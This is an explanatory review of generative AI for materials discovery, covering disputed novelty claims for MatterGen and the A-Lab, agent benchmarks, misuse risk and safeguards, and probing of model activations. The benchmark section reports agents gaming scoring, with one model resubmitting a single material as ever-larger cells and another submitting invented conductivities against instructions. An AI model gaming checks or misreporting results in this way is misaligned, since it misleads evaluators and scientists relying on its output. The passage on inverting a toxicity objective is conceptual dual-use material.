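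Juelsholt also disputes that the laboratory made TaCr₂O₆. He refitted the published diffraction pattern and obtained Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, a composition about midway between the reported compound and TaCrO₄. The original refinement had set the atoms' vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible. Vibrations and composition both affect the heights of the diffraction peaks, so an error in one can distort the estimate of the other. Juelsholt's fit is closer to the data, with a misfit score (χ²) of 1.5 compared with 3.6 for the original.

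However, the new composition is not certain either. Juelsholt had to assume a correction for an instrument whose details were not published, and he recommends measuring the sample again. The amount of Cr₂O₃ in the sample does not settle the question, because each analysis found roughly what its own composition predicts. The starting powders contained two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom. TaCr₂O₆ would use up all the chromium and leave no Cr₂O₃, and the original analysis found 2%. With Juelsholt's composition, the leftover chromium would make up about 14% of the sample as Cr₂O₃, and he found 10%.

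The chromium charges do not show which composition is right either. If tantalum has its usual charge of +5, half the chromium in TaCr₂O₆ must be +4, an uncommon charge that one referee questioned. Zeni and colleagues found both +3 and +4 chromium using X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which measures charges near the surface. But Juelsholt's composition would also contain +4 chromium, about a quarter of the total.

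Juelsholt's claim that MatterGen predicted a compound from its training data goes too far. The training set contained three ordered versions of TaCrO₄, but he acknowledges that nobody had reported the composition TaCr₂O₆. His narrower claim is much stronger. He points out that chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of rutile oxides, and that MatterGen generated another composition in that series. Whether such a composition counts as a new material is a matter of convention, but it is a weak demonstration of discovery.

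Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, so his paper contains no reply from them. In their earlier response to the referees, they had called the material novel and described the disorder openly.

### Control without novelty

Even if Juelsholt is right about novelty, the experiment can still provide some evidence about targeting. TaCrO₄ has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, so MatterGen, when asked for 200 GPa, generated a structure from a family of stiff oxides. Disorder probably had little effect on the bulk modulus, since DFT gave 219 GPa for two other ordered arrangements of TaCr₂O₆, almost the same as for the generated one. It could have a much larger effect on properties that depend more on which atoms are neighbours, such as magnetism.

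One sample cannot show how accurately the model follows a request. The structure was generated from a request for 200 GPa, but the average measurement of 158 GPa is closer to the 150 GPa request. Better evidence comes from 101 generated structures that matched experimentally verified crystals absent from the training set. Zeni and colleagues calculated the bulk moduli of 95 of these with DFT, and the values differed from the requests by 23 GPa on average. This is evidence that the model can control the calculated bulk modulus of crystals that exist, but not that it can control the measured values.

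Juelsholt also argues that a model able to predict stiffness should have proposed TaCrO₄, which is stiffer than the sample. This argument is weak because the team requested a value near 200 GPa, not the stiffest compound in the series. The filters also removed known structures, so MatterGen could have generated TaCrO₄ and the team would never have considered it for synthesis.

He also looked for known compounds among MatterGen's other published candidates and found only some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already identified as probable ordered versions of disordered rock salts. One of them, Mn₅Fe₃O₈, has a cell 1.96 times as tall as it is wide. If the ratio were exactly 2, its diffraction pattern would be identical to that of rock salt with manganese and iron mixed at random.

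### Lattice patterns from SCIGEN

A request can also specify a pattern of atoms, which is easier to verify than stiffness. Okabe, Cheng and colleagues did this with SCIGEN, described in *Structural constraint integration in a generative model for the discovery of quantum materials* (2025). Before each denoising step, SCIGEN overwrites some of the atoms with a noised copy of the required pattern, and the diffusion model fills in the rest. The patterns included honeycombs and kagome lattices (networks of triangles joined at their corners), in which physicists look for unusual magnetic states.

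The team generated about ten million structures, and roughly one in ten passed a series of stability filters. The team ran DFT on 26,000 of these and judged 53% structurally stable. A classifier predicted magnetic order in 41% of the relaxed structures.

The SCIGEN team made two compounds, TiPd₀.₂₂Bi₀.₈₈ and Ti₀.₅Pd₁.₅Sb. The first is paramagnetic (weakly attracted by a magnetic field) and the second is diamagnetic (weakly repelled by one). Neither shows the exotic magnetism that motivates the search. Their fractional formulas also differ from the whole-number ratios typical of generated crystals. SCIGEN gives strong control over the geometry of generated structures, but two syntheses are little evidence of how often synthesized materials have that geometry, or whether it produces the desired behaviour.

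### The A-Lab and automated identification

MatterGen's referee had cited criticism of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. The A-Lab's targets came from computed databases, not from a crystal generator, but it too had to establish what its furnace had produced. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described how robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the diffraction patterns. Machine-learning models proposed the recipes and identified the products, and another algorithm chose new recipes when the first ones failed.

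The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that none was new. Seven of the 41 were only partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues excluded these seven and added two compounds made with human help, for a total of 36 full successes. They found at least one serious problem with 35 of the 36.

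| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was identified correctly but was already in the ICSD | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the most common problem. The predicted crystal has the rock salt structure, with magnesium and nickel in ordered positions. This order would produce an extra diffraction peak near 21°, which the measured pattern lacks. The cell edge of 4.203 Å matches that expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide. The laboratory therefore made the right composition, but in a disordered form that belongs to a series chemists had studied for years.

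Five other targets were versions of lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues note that these compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. For one target, the predicted and known structures have almost identical diffraction patterns, and a mixture of the known compound and tin oxide explains the data.

The underlying mistake was to test whether the target could explain a pattern without properly testing whether known compounds could too. An automated laboratory is especially prone to this mistake because it always has a target to look for. Leeman and colleagues' own fits are limited because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they did not claim the fits were definitive.

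Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in an *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes. After refining the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis. The 36 confirmed compounds are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted, because the two groups used different criteria.

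Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues ask whether the product differs from every known material. All 36 products could therefore meet the first standard without any of them being a new material. The dispute over the poor fits, however, is about evidence. Szymanski and colleagues say that each of the 36 patterns requires the target for a satisfactory fit, but Leeman and colleagues explain several of them with known compounds alone.

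The failures are less controversial, and they show the limits of the convex hull as a guide. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. In one case a starting material evaporated, and in another the sample melted and formed a glass. Three failures probably came from errors in the calculations. The last target was metastable, and more stable compounds formed instead. All 57 targets were on or very near the hull, and their computed stability showed no clear relation to success.

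### Recipes from language models and diffusion models

Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, can now run much of the computational search. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, tests how well they do it. The company asked seven models for new insulating materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. A successful candidate needed a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, a dielectric constant below 10 and a minimum stiffness, and its atoms had to return to their places after small displacements. The published criteria do not limit energy above hull, so a candidate far above the hull could pass.

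All seven models found candidates that passed, more than 500 in total. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. The models also had to propose a way to make each material as a thin film, and they did far worse at this.

| Model | Critically flawed | Could attempt, unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
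| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

These verdicts come from a language model that applied criteria written by specialists, who also reviewed and calibrated its grading. They are predictions about recipes, not laboratory results. Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, but has not reported an outcome. The company works in the field it is testing, and its results need independent replication.

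The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating blocks, which the novelty check treated as different crystals. Reducing every structure to its smallest repeating block before comparison would have prevented this. In another run, the model made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although the instructions required calculated values and the grader would recompute them.

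DiffSyn, a diffusion model from MIT, generates synthesis recipes rather than crystal structures. Given a structure, it proposes combinations of temperature, time and ingredient proportions. It was trained on more than 23,000 recipes published over 50 years. Technology Networks' *AI Model Guides Scientists Through the Synthesis of Complex Materials*, a republished MIT press release, reports that DiffSyn can sample 1,000 recipes in under a minute. Earlier models gave only one recipe per material, though a material can often be made in several ways.

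The MIT team tested DiffSyn on zeolites, porous crystals that can take days or weeks to form, and used its suggestions to make a new one with improved thermal stability. The release does not include the number of failed attempts. Zeolites also have a long published record for a model to learn from, while generated crystals of an unfamiliar type have none. DiffSyn's success therefore does not contradict the poor results for thin films.

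### Documented and anticipated harms

The best-documented harm is false or exaggerated claims of discovery. Leeman and colleagues criticized the A-Lab's results in print about three months after the original paper, but the correction came nearly two years later. Old claims can also persist after a correction. The copy of the A-Lab paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, has a corrected abstract, but the summary line after it still reports 41 novel compounds. A separate US government record, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, still has the original abstract.

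Laboratories have also lost time, although nobody has measured how much of that time was lost to unreliable predictions. Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets. Most of the missed targets had slow reactions, a problem with the procedure that better crystal predictions would not fix. Discovered Materials says that a single thin-film experiment often costs hundreds of dollars. At $200 each, trying all of its roughly 500 recipes would cost about $100,000, and its grader rated only one of them worth attempting.

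Databases also contain errors, but generators did not cause the known examples. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project listed a rutile oxide with two tantalum atoms per chromium atom as experimentally verified, although experiments show that the structure distorts at that composition. Models trained on the database can learn this error. The A-Lab's problems with disorder likewise began with computed entries that listed known, disordered materials as new, ordered ones. Generators could add such entries much faster than people can check them, but this harm is still only anticipated.

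An automated laboratory could also compound its own errors. The A-Lab records which pairs of substances react and what they form, then skips recipes whose outcome it can infer from those records. This can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%. But if the software misidentifies a product, the laboratory may rule out recipes that would have worked, and no later experiment would reveal the mistake. No published case shows this happening. The risk may grow as software makes more decisions. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments.

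Physical danger is also an anticipated harm. Discovered Materials describes some of the agents' recipes as dangerous to try but reports no accidents from them. The A-Lab reduces the risk by accepting only targets that calculations predict will not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. That check applies to the intended compound, so it offers less protection if the furnace produces something else.

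## Evidence on misuse and on restricting outputs

Someone could also use a crystal generator that works as intended to look for a dangerous material. The research literature appears to contain no documented case of this, but that is weak reassurance because misuse could easily go unnoticed. For example, Hugging Face, the website that distributes MatterGen's weights, doesn't track how often people download them. The available evidence comes from one computer demonstration with drug-like molecules, the judgement of weapons experts, and developers' own documents.

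### A drug-discovery objective in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses machine learning to find drugs, had a molecule generator called MegaSyn whose objective penalised predicted toxicity. The company's researchers turned the penalty into a reward while preparing a talk on misuse for Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on security risks from biology and chemistry. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that MegaSyn then generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), this took under six hours and only a couple of changes.

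A simplified version of such an objective is

$$r(x) = a(x) - \lambda\, t(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is a molecule's predicted usefulness, $t(x)$ is its predicted toxicity, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A negative $\lambda$ rewards toxicity. Suppose toxicity scores among the generator's ordinary outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the penalty tilts that distribution by a factor of $e^{-2t}$. The share of outputs that score above 2 then falls from 2.3% to 0.003%. With the sign reversed, the share is 50%. A toxicity predictor that developers build as a safeguard is therefore also useful to a misuser, and publishing it carries a risk of its own.

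The experiment proved that reversing the objective is easy, but not that doing so would lead to a weapon. Nobody made the candidates, measured their toxicity or tested whether they could be delivered as a weapon. The figure of 40,000 counts molecules that a predictor scored as toxic. The number of dangerous molecules could be much smaller, because selecting for extreme predictions favours overestimates. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a "computational proof".

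The researchers briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the result, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Hendrix reported in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* that they recommended ethics training for science and computing students and a code of conduct for companies. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), Chris von Csefalvay dismissed the threat as an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents.

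### From molecules to crystals

The same reversal is possible for crystals, because guidance and rewards can steer a generator toward a property or away from it. However, a new arrangement of toxic elements adds little to the danger those elements already pose. Inorganic solids often poison people by dissolving and releasing ions, which destroys the arrangement that the generator designed. The danger then depends mostly on which elements the crystal contained, their chemical form, and how easily the crystal dissolved. Small molecules differ because they often act on the body by fitting into proteins, so a new molecular shape can be a new poison.

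Someone trying to misuse a materials model would also need a toxicity predictor for crystals. Drug developers have long collected toxicity data on small molecules, but comparable data probably do not exist for thousands of inorganic crystals. MatterGen could not have repeated the 2022 experiment because it does not cover organic crystals or non-crystalline materials.

Arrangement matters more for physical properties such as strength, and a generator could help someone seeking a better material for military use. Reviews of the field give little detail on such cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) raises the possibility of a model proposing a hazardous or easily weaponised material, but its example is the design of toxic substances. *Artificial Intelligence and Generative Models for Materials Discovery* (2025) also treats misuse as a possibility. It mentions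 toxic chemicals and unstable compounds, and suggests borrowing safety protocols from synthetic biology.

### What experts expect

The most systematic collection of expert opinion is *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It examines how AI could affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the year-long study, which combined interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Specialists answered only the parts they knew about, so most core questions on chemical weapons received 17 to 34 responses.

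Bajema and Zarka divide the development of a weapon into research, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, weaponisation and delivery. A generator mainly helps with research. The chemical experts strongly agreed that AI can help predict toxicity and design new molecules, but they stressed that making and weaponising a chemical agent takes skilled people, suitable facilities and safe handling. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. The study describes AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps those who already have expertise much more than it helps novices.

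Bajema and Zarka add that traditional agents are already effective, so most people who want a chemical weapon have little reason to invent a new one. They also criticise risk assessments that consider only capability. Non-state groups have rarely acted on their interest in such weapons, and conventional weapons are usually easier to obtain and control.

The study is less clear about who benefits most. The main text names states with strong technical programmes, but the appendix says that mid-level actors gain the greatest advantage from AI in biological and chemical weapons. The difference matters for safeguards because restricting access to a public model would hardly affect a state, which could train its own, but a small group with some chemistry training might depend on what it can download.

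Crystal generators also don't fit the study's two categories of AI. The study describes generative tools as general models trained on internet data, and predictive tools as specialised, expensive and often hard to obtain. MatterGen is generative, but it is also specialised and free. It can produce 1,000 structures in about two hours on a single graphics processor of a type introduced in 2017. The study counts the cost of specialised AI as a barrier for weaker groups. That barrier is much smaller for crystal generators, but the barriers to making and handling a material are unchanged.

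In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jogalekar (2025) argues for more concern. He accepts that controls on starting materials have been a major obstacle to chemical attacks, but argues that these controls rely on lists of known compounds and classes, while software can propose compounds that no list covers. The lists also change slowly. In one case, 27 months passed between the first use of a new agent and its addition to the international list. Jogalekar wants regulators to assess compounds by their predicted effects as well as their structures.

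Jogalekar concludes that AI makes the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". Bajema and Zarka also expect a marginal effect on newcomers to chemical weapons, so they and Jogalekar disagree mostly about how much a small effect matters. Jogalekar thinks even a few more successful attacks could destabilise a country. Bajema and Zarka, writing for officials who must divide limited resources among many threats, warn that overreaction has downsides too. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) is closer to Jogalekar's view, arguing that existing barriers are no reason for complacency because lowering them even slightly can help a malicious user.

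None of these works measures the effect. The survey records opinions, mostly from people in the United States and allied countries, and Jogalekar's article contains no experiment. His argument about lists is also weaker for inorganic crystals. If the hazard comes mainly from the elements, a rule that names those elements covers every arrangement of them, including ones nobody has generated yet.

### What developers have written about risk

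Developers of materials models often write only one or two sentences about misuse. Three recent papers answer a standard checklist question about safeguards for high-risk models. One, *CrystalREPA* (2026), marks the question as not applicable because the work uses existing benchmark data and releases nothing its authors consider high-risk. Another, *LLM Meets Diffusion* (2025), which combines a language model with a diffusion model to generate crystals, states that it poses no such risks. These answers may well be right, but neither paper explains how its authors assessed the materials the model could generate.

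*MSP-LLM* (2026) describes a language model that plans how to synthesise inorganic materials. The paper states that the model poses no significant risk of misuse because it was fine-tuned only to output synthesis plans, but a model this narrow could still be harmful. If making a material is the main obstacle to misuse, a good synthesis planner deserves more scrutiny than a crystal generator. Language models' poor results with thin-film recipes suggest that the present risk is low, and they are a better argument for this than the narrow fine-tuning.

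*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) acknowledges that a chemistry model could help someone make toxic compounds, and that a model that explains its reasoning could help malicious users as well as legitimate chemists. It also argues that people with enough expertise to misuse the model could often find the same knowledge elsewhere.

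### Why MatterGen lacks some elements

In MatterGen's model card, Zeni and colleagues list crystals containing any element missing from the training data as out of scope. These elements include uranium and plutonium, so leaving them out could look like a safety measure.

Microsoft (2025) gives a different reason in a data summary from December 2025, explaining that leaving out certain elements and large cells served the "intended model scope and computational feasibility". The choice of elements supports this explanation, since someone designing a safety filter would probably have chosen differently. The filter removed the noble gases, which are chemically harmless but rarely form compounds, and kept lead, mercury, arsenic and cadmium. It also kept polonium, a highly radioactive element, because the cut-off removed only atomic numbers above 84 and polonium's is 84.

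The exclusion may still have a small safety benefit, because an ordinary user is unlikely to get a uranium compound from the released model. But MatterGen's MIT licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it with almost no conditions. "Out of scope" is a warning about where not to rely on the model and does not forbid anything. The card also lists fine-tuning on the user's own data as an intended use. A user with suitable data and enough skill could try to train the missing elements back in, and the developers would have no way to notice.

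Microsoft's Azure catalogue also offers a hosted version of Zeni and colleagues' model, with the same exclusions listed. A hosted service can record requests and block outputs, but these controls affect only people who choose to use the service, because everyone else can download the weights.

One argument against restricting the model is that much of the independent evidence about its weaknesses would not exist if only Microsoft could run it.

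### NIST's framework and small scientific models

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a general method for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no final version as of December 2025.

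The draft defines risk by the probability and size of a harm, and counts only the risk a model adds to what people can already do. A developer first describes who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way, and how this would cause harm. For chemical and biological threats, the developer then considers how severe the harm would be, how much difference the model would make, and how likely the model is to help someone past a real barrier. The draft also notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than the model does.

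This approach works well for crystal generators. MatterGen should be compared with public databases and element substitution, which were available long before it. Negishi and Walsh found that substitution can reproduce most of MatterGen's new structures, so the model adds fairly little to what a competent chemist could already propose. The remaining structures might matter more, but nobody has assessed them for hazards.

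NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model fits much less well. Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. MatterGen has 46.8 million parameters and was trained only on crystals. In a footnote to the draft, NIST acknowledges that many smaller, specialised models can also cause harm when misused, but it leaves them out of scope. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) had noted in its comments on the first draft that some AI models for biology also fall outside the definition.

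Many of the recommended tests and safeguards are also designed for models that answer in words. Evaluators can ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions and have experts grade the reply, and developers can train it to refuse. A crystal generator receives a list of elements or a number, and a request for a band gap of 3 eV does not reveal why the user wants the material. NIST itself notes that specialised chemical and biological models usually need other methods of evaluation. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without a model, could suit a crystal generator. Participants could look for a harmless material with an unusual property, and the control group could do so by searching databases and substituting elements in known crystals.

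### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exclusion | Elements or structures that the developer names in advance | Materials that the model can infer from related ones | Anyone with the weights and suitable data |
| Output screening | Named elements, and hazards that a predictor recognises | Hazards that nobody listed or that the predictor misjudges | Anyone who runs the model on their own computer |
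| Access limits | Unvetted users and suspicious patterns of use | Approved users with harmful aims, and requests that look ordinary | The developer, by releasing the weights |
| Checks at synthesis | Controlled starting materials, and declared targets | Uncontrolled materials used in a private laboratory | Suppliers, laboratories and governments |

The first two safeguards work best when the unwanted class is a list of elements, but even a perfect element filter can block useful research. Blocking uranium, for example, would also block research on materials that safely store nuclear waste.

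A screen for hazardous properties or suspicious behaviour will miss some malicious requests and flag some legitimate ones. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* warns that false alarms could obstruct legitimate research. Suppose 10 out of a million requests are malicious, and a screen flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It catches nine malicious requests and also flags about 10,000 legitimate ones. Human reviewers would then have to identify the nine, probably with little information beyond a formula and a target value.

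Access limits could reduce this burden by admitting only identified users, but developers have to choose them before release. NIST recommends that developers consider offering hosted access for a period before publishing a model's weights, because after publication they can do little to withdraw the model or prevent changes to it. MatterGen's weights are already public, so its developers can no longer make this choice. NIST also suggests training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, although it describes current safeguards in general as often brittle.

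Checks at synthesis remain in place even if someone changes the model. NIST gives an example from biology, where companies can screen DNA orders. This works because customers must tell the company which sequence they want. Inorganic crystals have no close equivalent. A chemist buys ordinary powders, and the structure forms later in the furnace, so a supplier can recognise a controlled ingredient but not the design.

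Automated laboratories could do better because they receive the target before they start. They could refuse hazardous targets, just as the A-Lab already avoids ones that would react with air. This check becomes more important as these laboratories take over practical work, because they could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge that Bajema and Zarka's experts rely on. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* also describes the risk that outsiders could take control of an automated laboratory. A check that runs in the same software as the planning system could then fail too, so a separate system or a person should approve the target.

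## What has been read from inside materials models

None of the safeguards above uses the generator's own activations. If researchers could read stability or toxicity from them, they might be able to detect or change a bad structure before the model finishes it. But most of the available evidence comes from other kinds of network. Of the four studies discussed here, two examine models that predict energies or other properties, one examines image models, and only *CrystalREPA* examines crystal generators.

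### Linear probes

To fit a linear probe, researchers run known crystals through a trained network without changing its weights and record the activations $h_j$ of every atom $j$. They average these over the $N$ atoms in the cell, so that crystals of different sizes give lists of the same length, and predict the property from a weighted sum:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j, \qquad \hat{y} = w \cdot \bar{h} + b.$$

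A common way to choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ is ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w\cdot\bar{h}_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over the labelled crystals $i$. The second term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise. The researchers then score the probe on crystals that they did not use for fitting, often with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average.

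For MatterGen, $w$ would contain 512 numbers. It gives the direction in activation space in which the predicted property rises fastest, so it is an obvious candidate for steering.

### What a high score can mean

A flexible probe may score well because it has enough capacity to fit almost anything, rather than because of what the network learned. According to Steier (2026, *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*), language researchers found that sufficiently expressive probes reach high accuracy even on random representations, and proposed control tasks to detect this. A simple control is to shuffle the labels, giving each crystal another crystal's band gap. If the probe still beats chance on new crystals, that suggests an error in the experiment.

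The network's design can also make a property readable before training. An untrained network still receives the elements and positions, and its random weights mix them into many combinations that a probe can use. Researchers therefore repeat the test on the same network with random weights.

The third problem is that some properties can be predicted from composition alone. If a network's activations encode which elements a crystal contains, a linear probe could predict the average year in which chemists discovered those elements, even though that date is irrelevant to modeling crystals. Band gap and formation energy also depend heavily on composition, so a probe that predicts them well may show only that the activations encode the formula. To test for this, researchers can compare the probe with a predictor given only the formula, or remove the part of the activations that the formula predicts.

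A result that passes all of these controls shows that the information is present, but the network may still not use it, just as it would not use the discovery dates. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as in activation patching.

### Properties that interatomic potentials were not trained on

Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, ran most of these controls on two interatomic potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, both trained on energies, forces and stresses. They passed 154,875 Materials Project crystals through each potential and tried to read nine properties from the activations, including five that the potentials had not been trained on. Their main probe was gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and can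 capture nonlinear patterns.

| Property | $R^2$ from composition alone | $R^2$ from ORB-v3 | $R^2$ from UMA-S | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Magnetic density | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Energy above hull | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.38–0.41 |

The band gap result is the most interesting, because the potentials were not trained on band gaps, yet training made the band gap much easier to read from them. Part of the score comes from separating metals, whose gap is zero, from non-metals. When Stepurko and Laulainen scored only the non-metals, $R^2$ was still 0.86 for ORB-v3 and 0.88 for UMA-S. Shuffling the labels reduced scores to chance, and keeping related compounds out of the test set lowered scores by at most 0.04.

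A high $R^2$ for bulk modulus is weak evidence of what a potential has learned, because a potential with random weights already gives about 0.9, close to what the formula gives alone. For magnetic density, even the trained potentials barely improve on the formula.

The best layer for reading a property also depends on the property. In both networks, the early layers mostly encode each atom's element, and density and bulk modulus are easiest to read there. Band gap becomes easier to read in deeper layers, with $R^2$ rising by 0.20 between ORB-v3's first representation and its best layer. A researcher who probes only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a network has no information about a property.

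Predictions with a high $R^2$ can also have errors that matter in practice. The typical error is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the property across the dataset. Energy above hull varies so widely among these crystals that an $R^2$ of 0.96 still leaves an error of 0.09 eV per atom, almost as large as the 0.1 eV threshold Zeni and colleagues used for stability. For band gap the error is 0.46 to 0.50 eV, which is small enough to separate metals, semiconductors and wide-gap insulators.

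Stepurko and Laulainen say that their results do not establish whether the potentials use this information to predict energies or forces. Neither potential generates crystals, although either could score a generator's outputs.

### Removing what composition predicts

Comparing a probe with a composition-only predictor leaves some doubt about where the extra accuracy comes from. Steier instead removes composition from the activations before fitting the probe. Let each row of $X$ hold the activations for one material and each row of $Z$ its composition, such as the fraction of each element. Ordinary least squares finds the matrix $\hat\beta$ that best predicts $X$ from $Z$, and the probe receives only the remainder:

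$$X_{\text{geom}} = X - Z\hat\beta.$$

Diamond and graphite, for example, have the same composition, so $Z\hat\beta$ is identical for both. Any difference between their original activations stays in the remainder, where a probe can use it. (The remainder can also contain information about which atoms are bonded, so "geometry" is a loose name for it.)

Steier tried to read the HOMO–LUMO gap, roughly a molecule's equivalent of a band gap, from inside ten models, using 2,000 small organic molecules. Composition alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.39. After the effect of composition was removed, the score ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 depending on the model, and the training objective seemed to matter more than the architecture. A network called PaiNN scored 0.53 when trained to predict the gap and 0.31 when trained to predict energy.

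A second architecture, MACE, showed a larger drop, from 0.44 to between 0.08 and 0.10. This comparison is less convincing because the energy-trained versions may have been poor models. Even before composition was removed, they gave an $R^2$ of only 0.29 to 0.34, less than composition alone. MACE trained on energies and forces from a large, varied set of crystals reached 0.36 after composition was removed, which suggests that broad data can partly make up for a different objective.

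Isomers are a good check on the method because they have the same formula but different structures, so composition alone can't distinguish them. Across 38,784 pairs of isomers, predictions from the composition part of PaiNN's activations picked the molecule with the larger gap 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Predictions from the remainder of the activations were correct 94.6% of the time.

Steier also fitted linear probes to three interatomic potentials on Materials Project crystals. Composition alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.53 for band gap, and the best potential raised it to 0.72. For formation energy, $R^2$ rose from 0.79 to 0.99. For density, it rose only from 0.92 to 0.95, because the elements largely determine density. None of Steier's models generates crystals or molecules, but the effect of the training objective is relevant to generators. Training a network to remove noise does not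 directly favor activations from which a simple probe can predict band gap.

One of Steier's failed experiments matters for excluding elements. After removing composition, he tried to read average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe correctly found nothing, but gradient-boosted trees recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.95, because the subtraction had removed only linear traces of composition. The same would probably happen if a developer tried to make a generator forget an element by deleting one direction from its activations. A linear test would indicate success, but the later layers, which are nonlinear, could still recover the element.

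Stepurko and Laulainen used the same type of nonlinear probe, but this problem does not undermine their main comparison because they gave the composition-only predictor the same kind of trees and did not try to subtract composition first.

### Rotations and sparse autoencoders

Rotating a crystal leaves the material unchanged, but it may change a network's activations. In UMA-S, some activations stay the same when the crystal rotates, and others rotate with it. Stepurko and Laulainen trained a probe on all of them to predict the crystal system, one of seven symmetry classes such as cubic, and got an F1 score of 0.90. When they applied the same probe to 1,000 randomly rotated test crystals, the score fell to 0.41, lower than the 0.52 they had got from composition alone on the full test set.

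The probe had relied on the orientation in which the Materials Project happens to store its crystals. When the researchers replaced the arrows with their lengths, which do not change under rotation, rotating the crystals barely changed the score (0.83 before and 0.81 after). Without the rotation test, the first probe would have looked better because it scored higher on the unrotated crystals.

Rotations cause a related problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which look for features without being given any labels. SAEs rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept a direction and activating only a few at a time. An SAE rewrites the activations $h$ as a combination of directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

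$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Many versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. An SAE for MatterGen might have 4,000 features for its 512 activations, with perhaps 20 active for any one atom. One of them might respond to oxygen atoms surrounded by six metal atoms.

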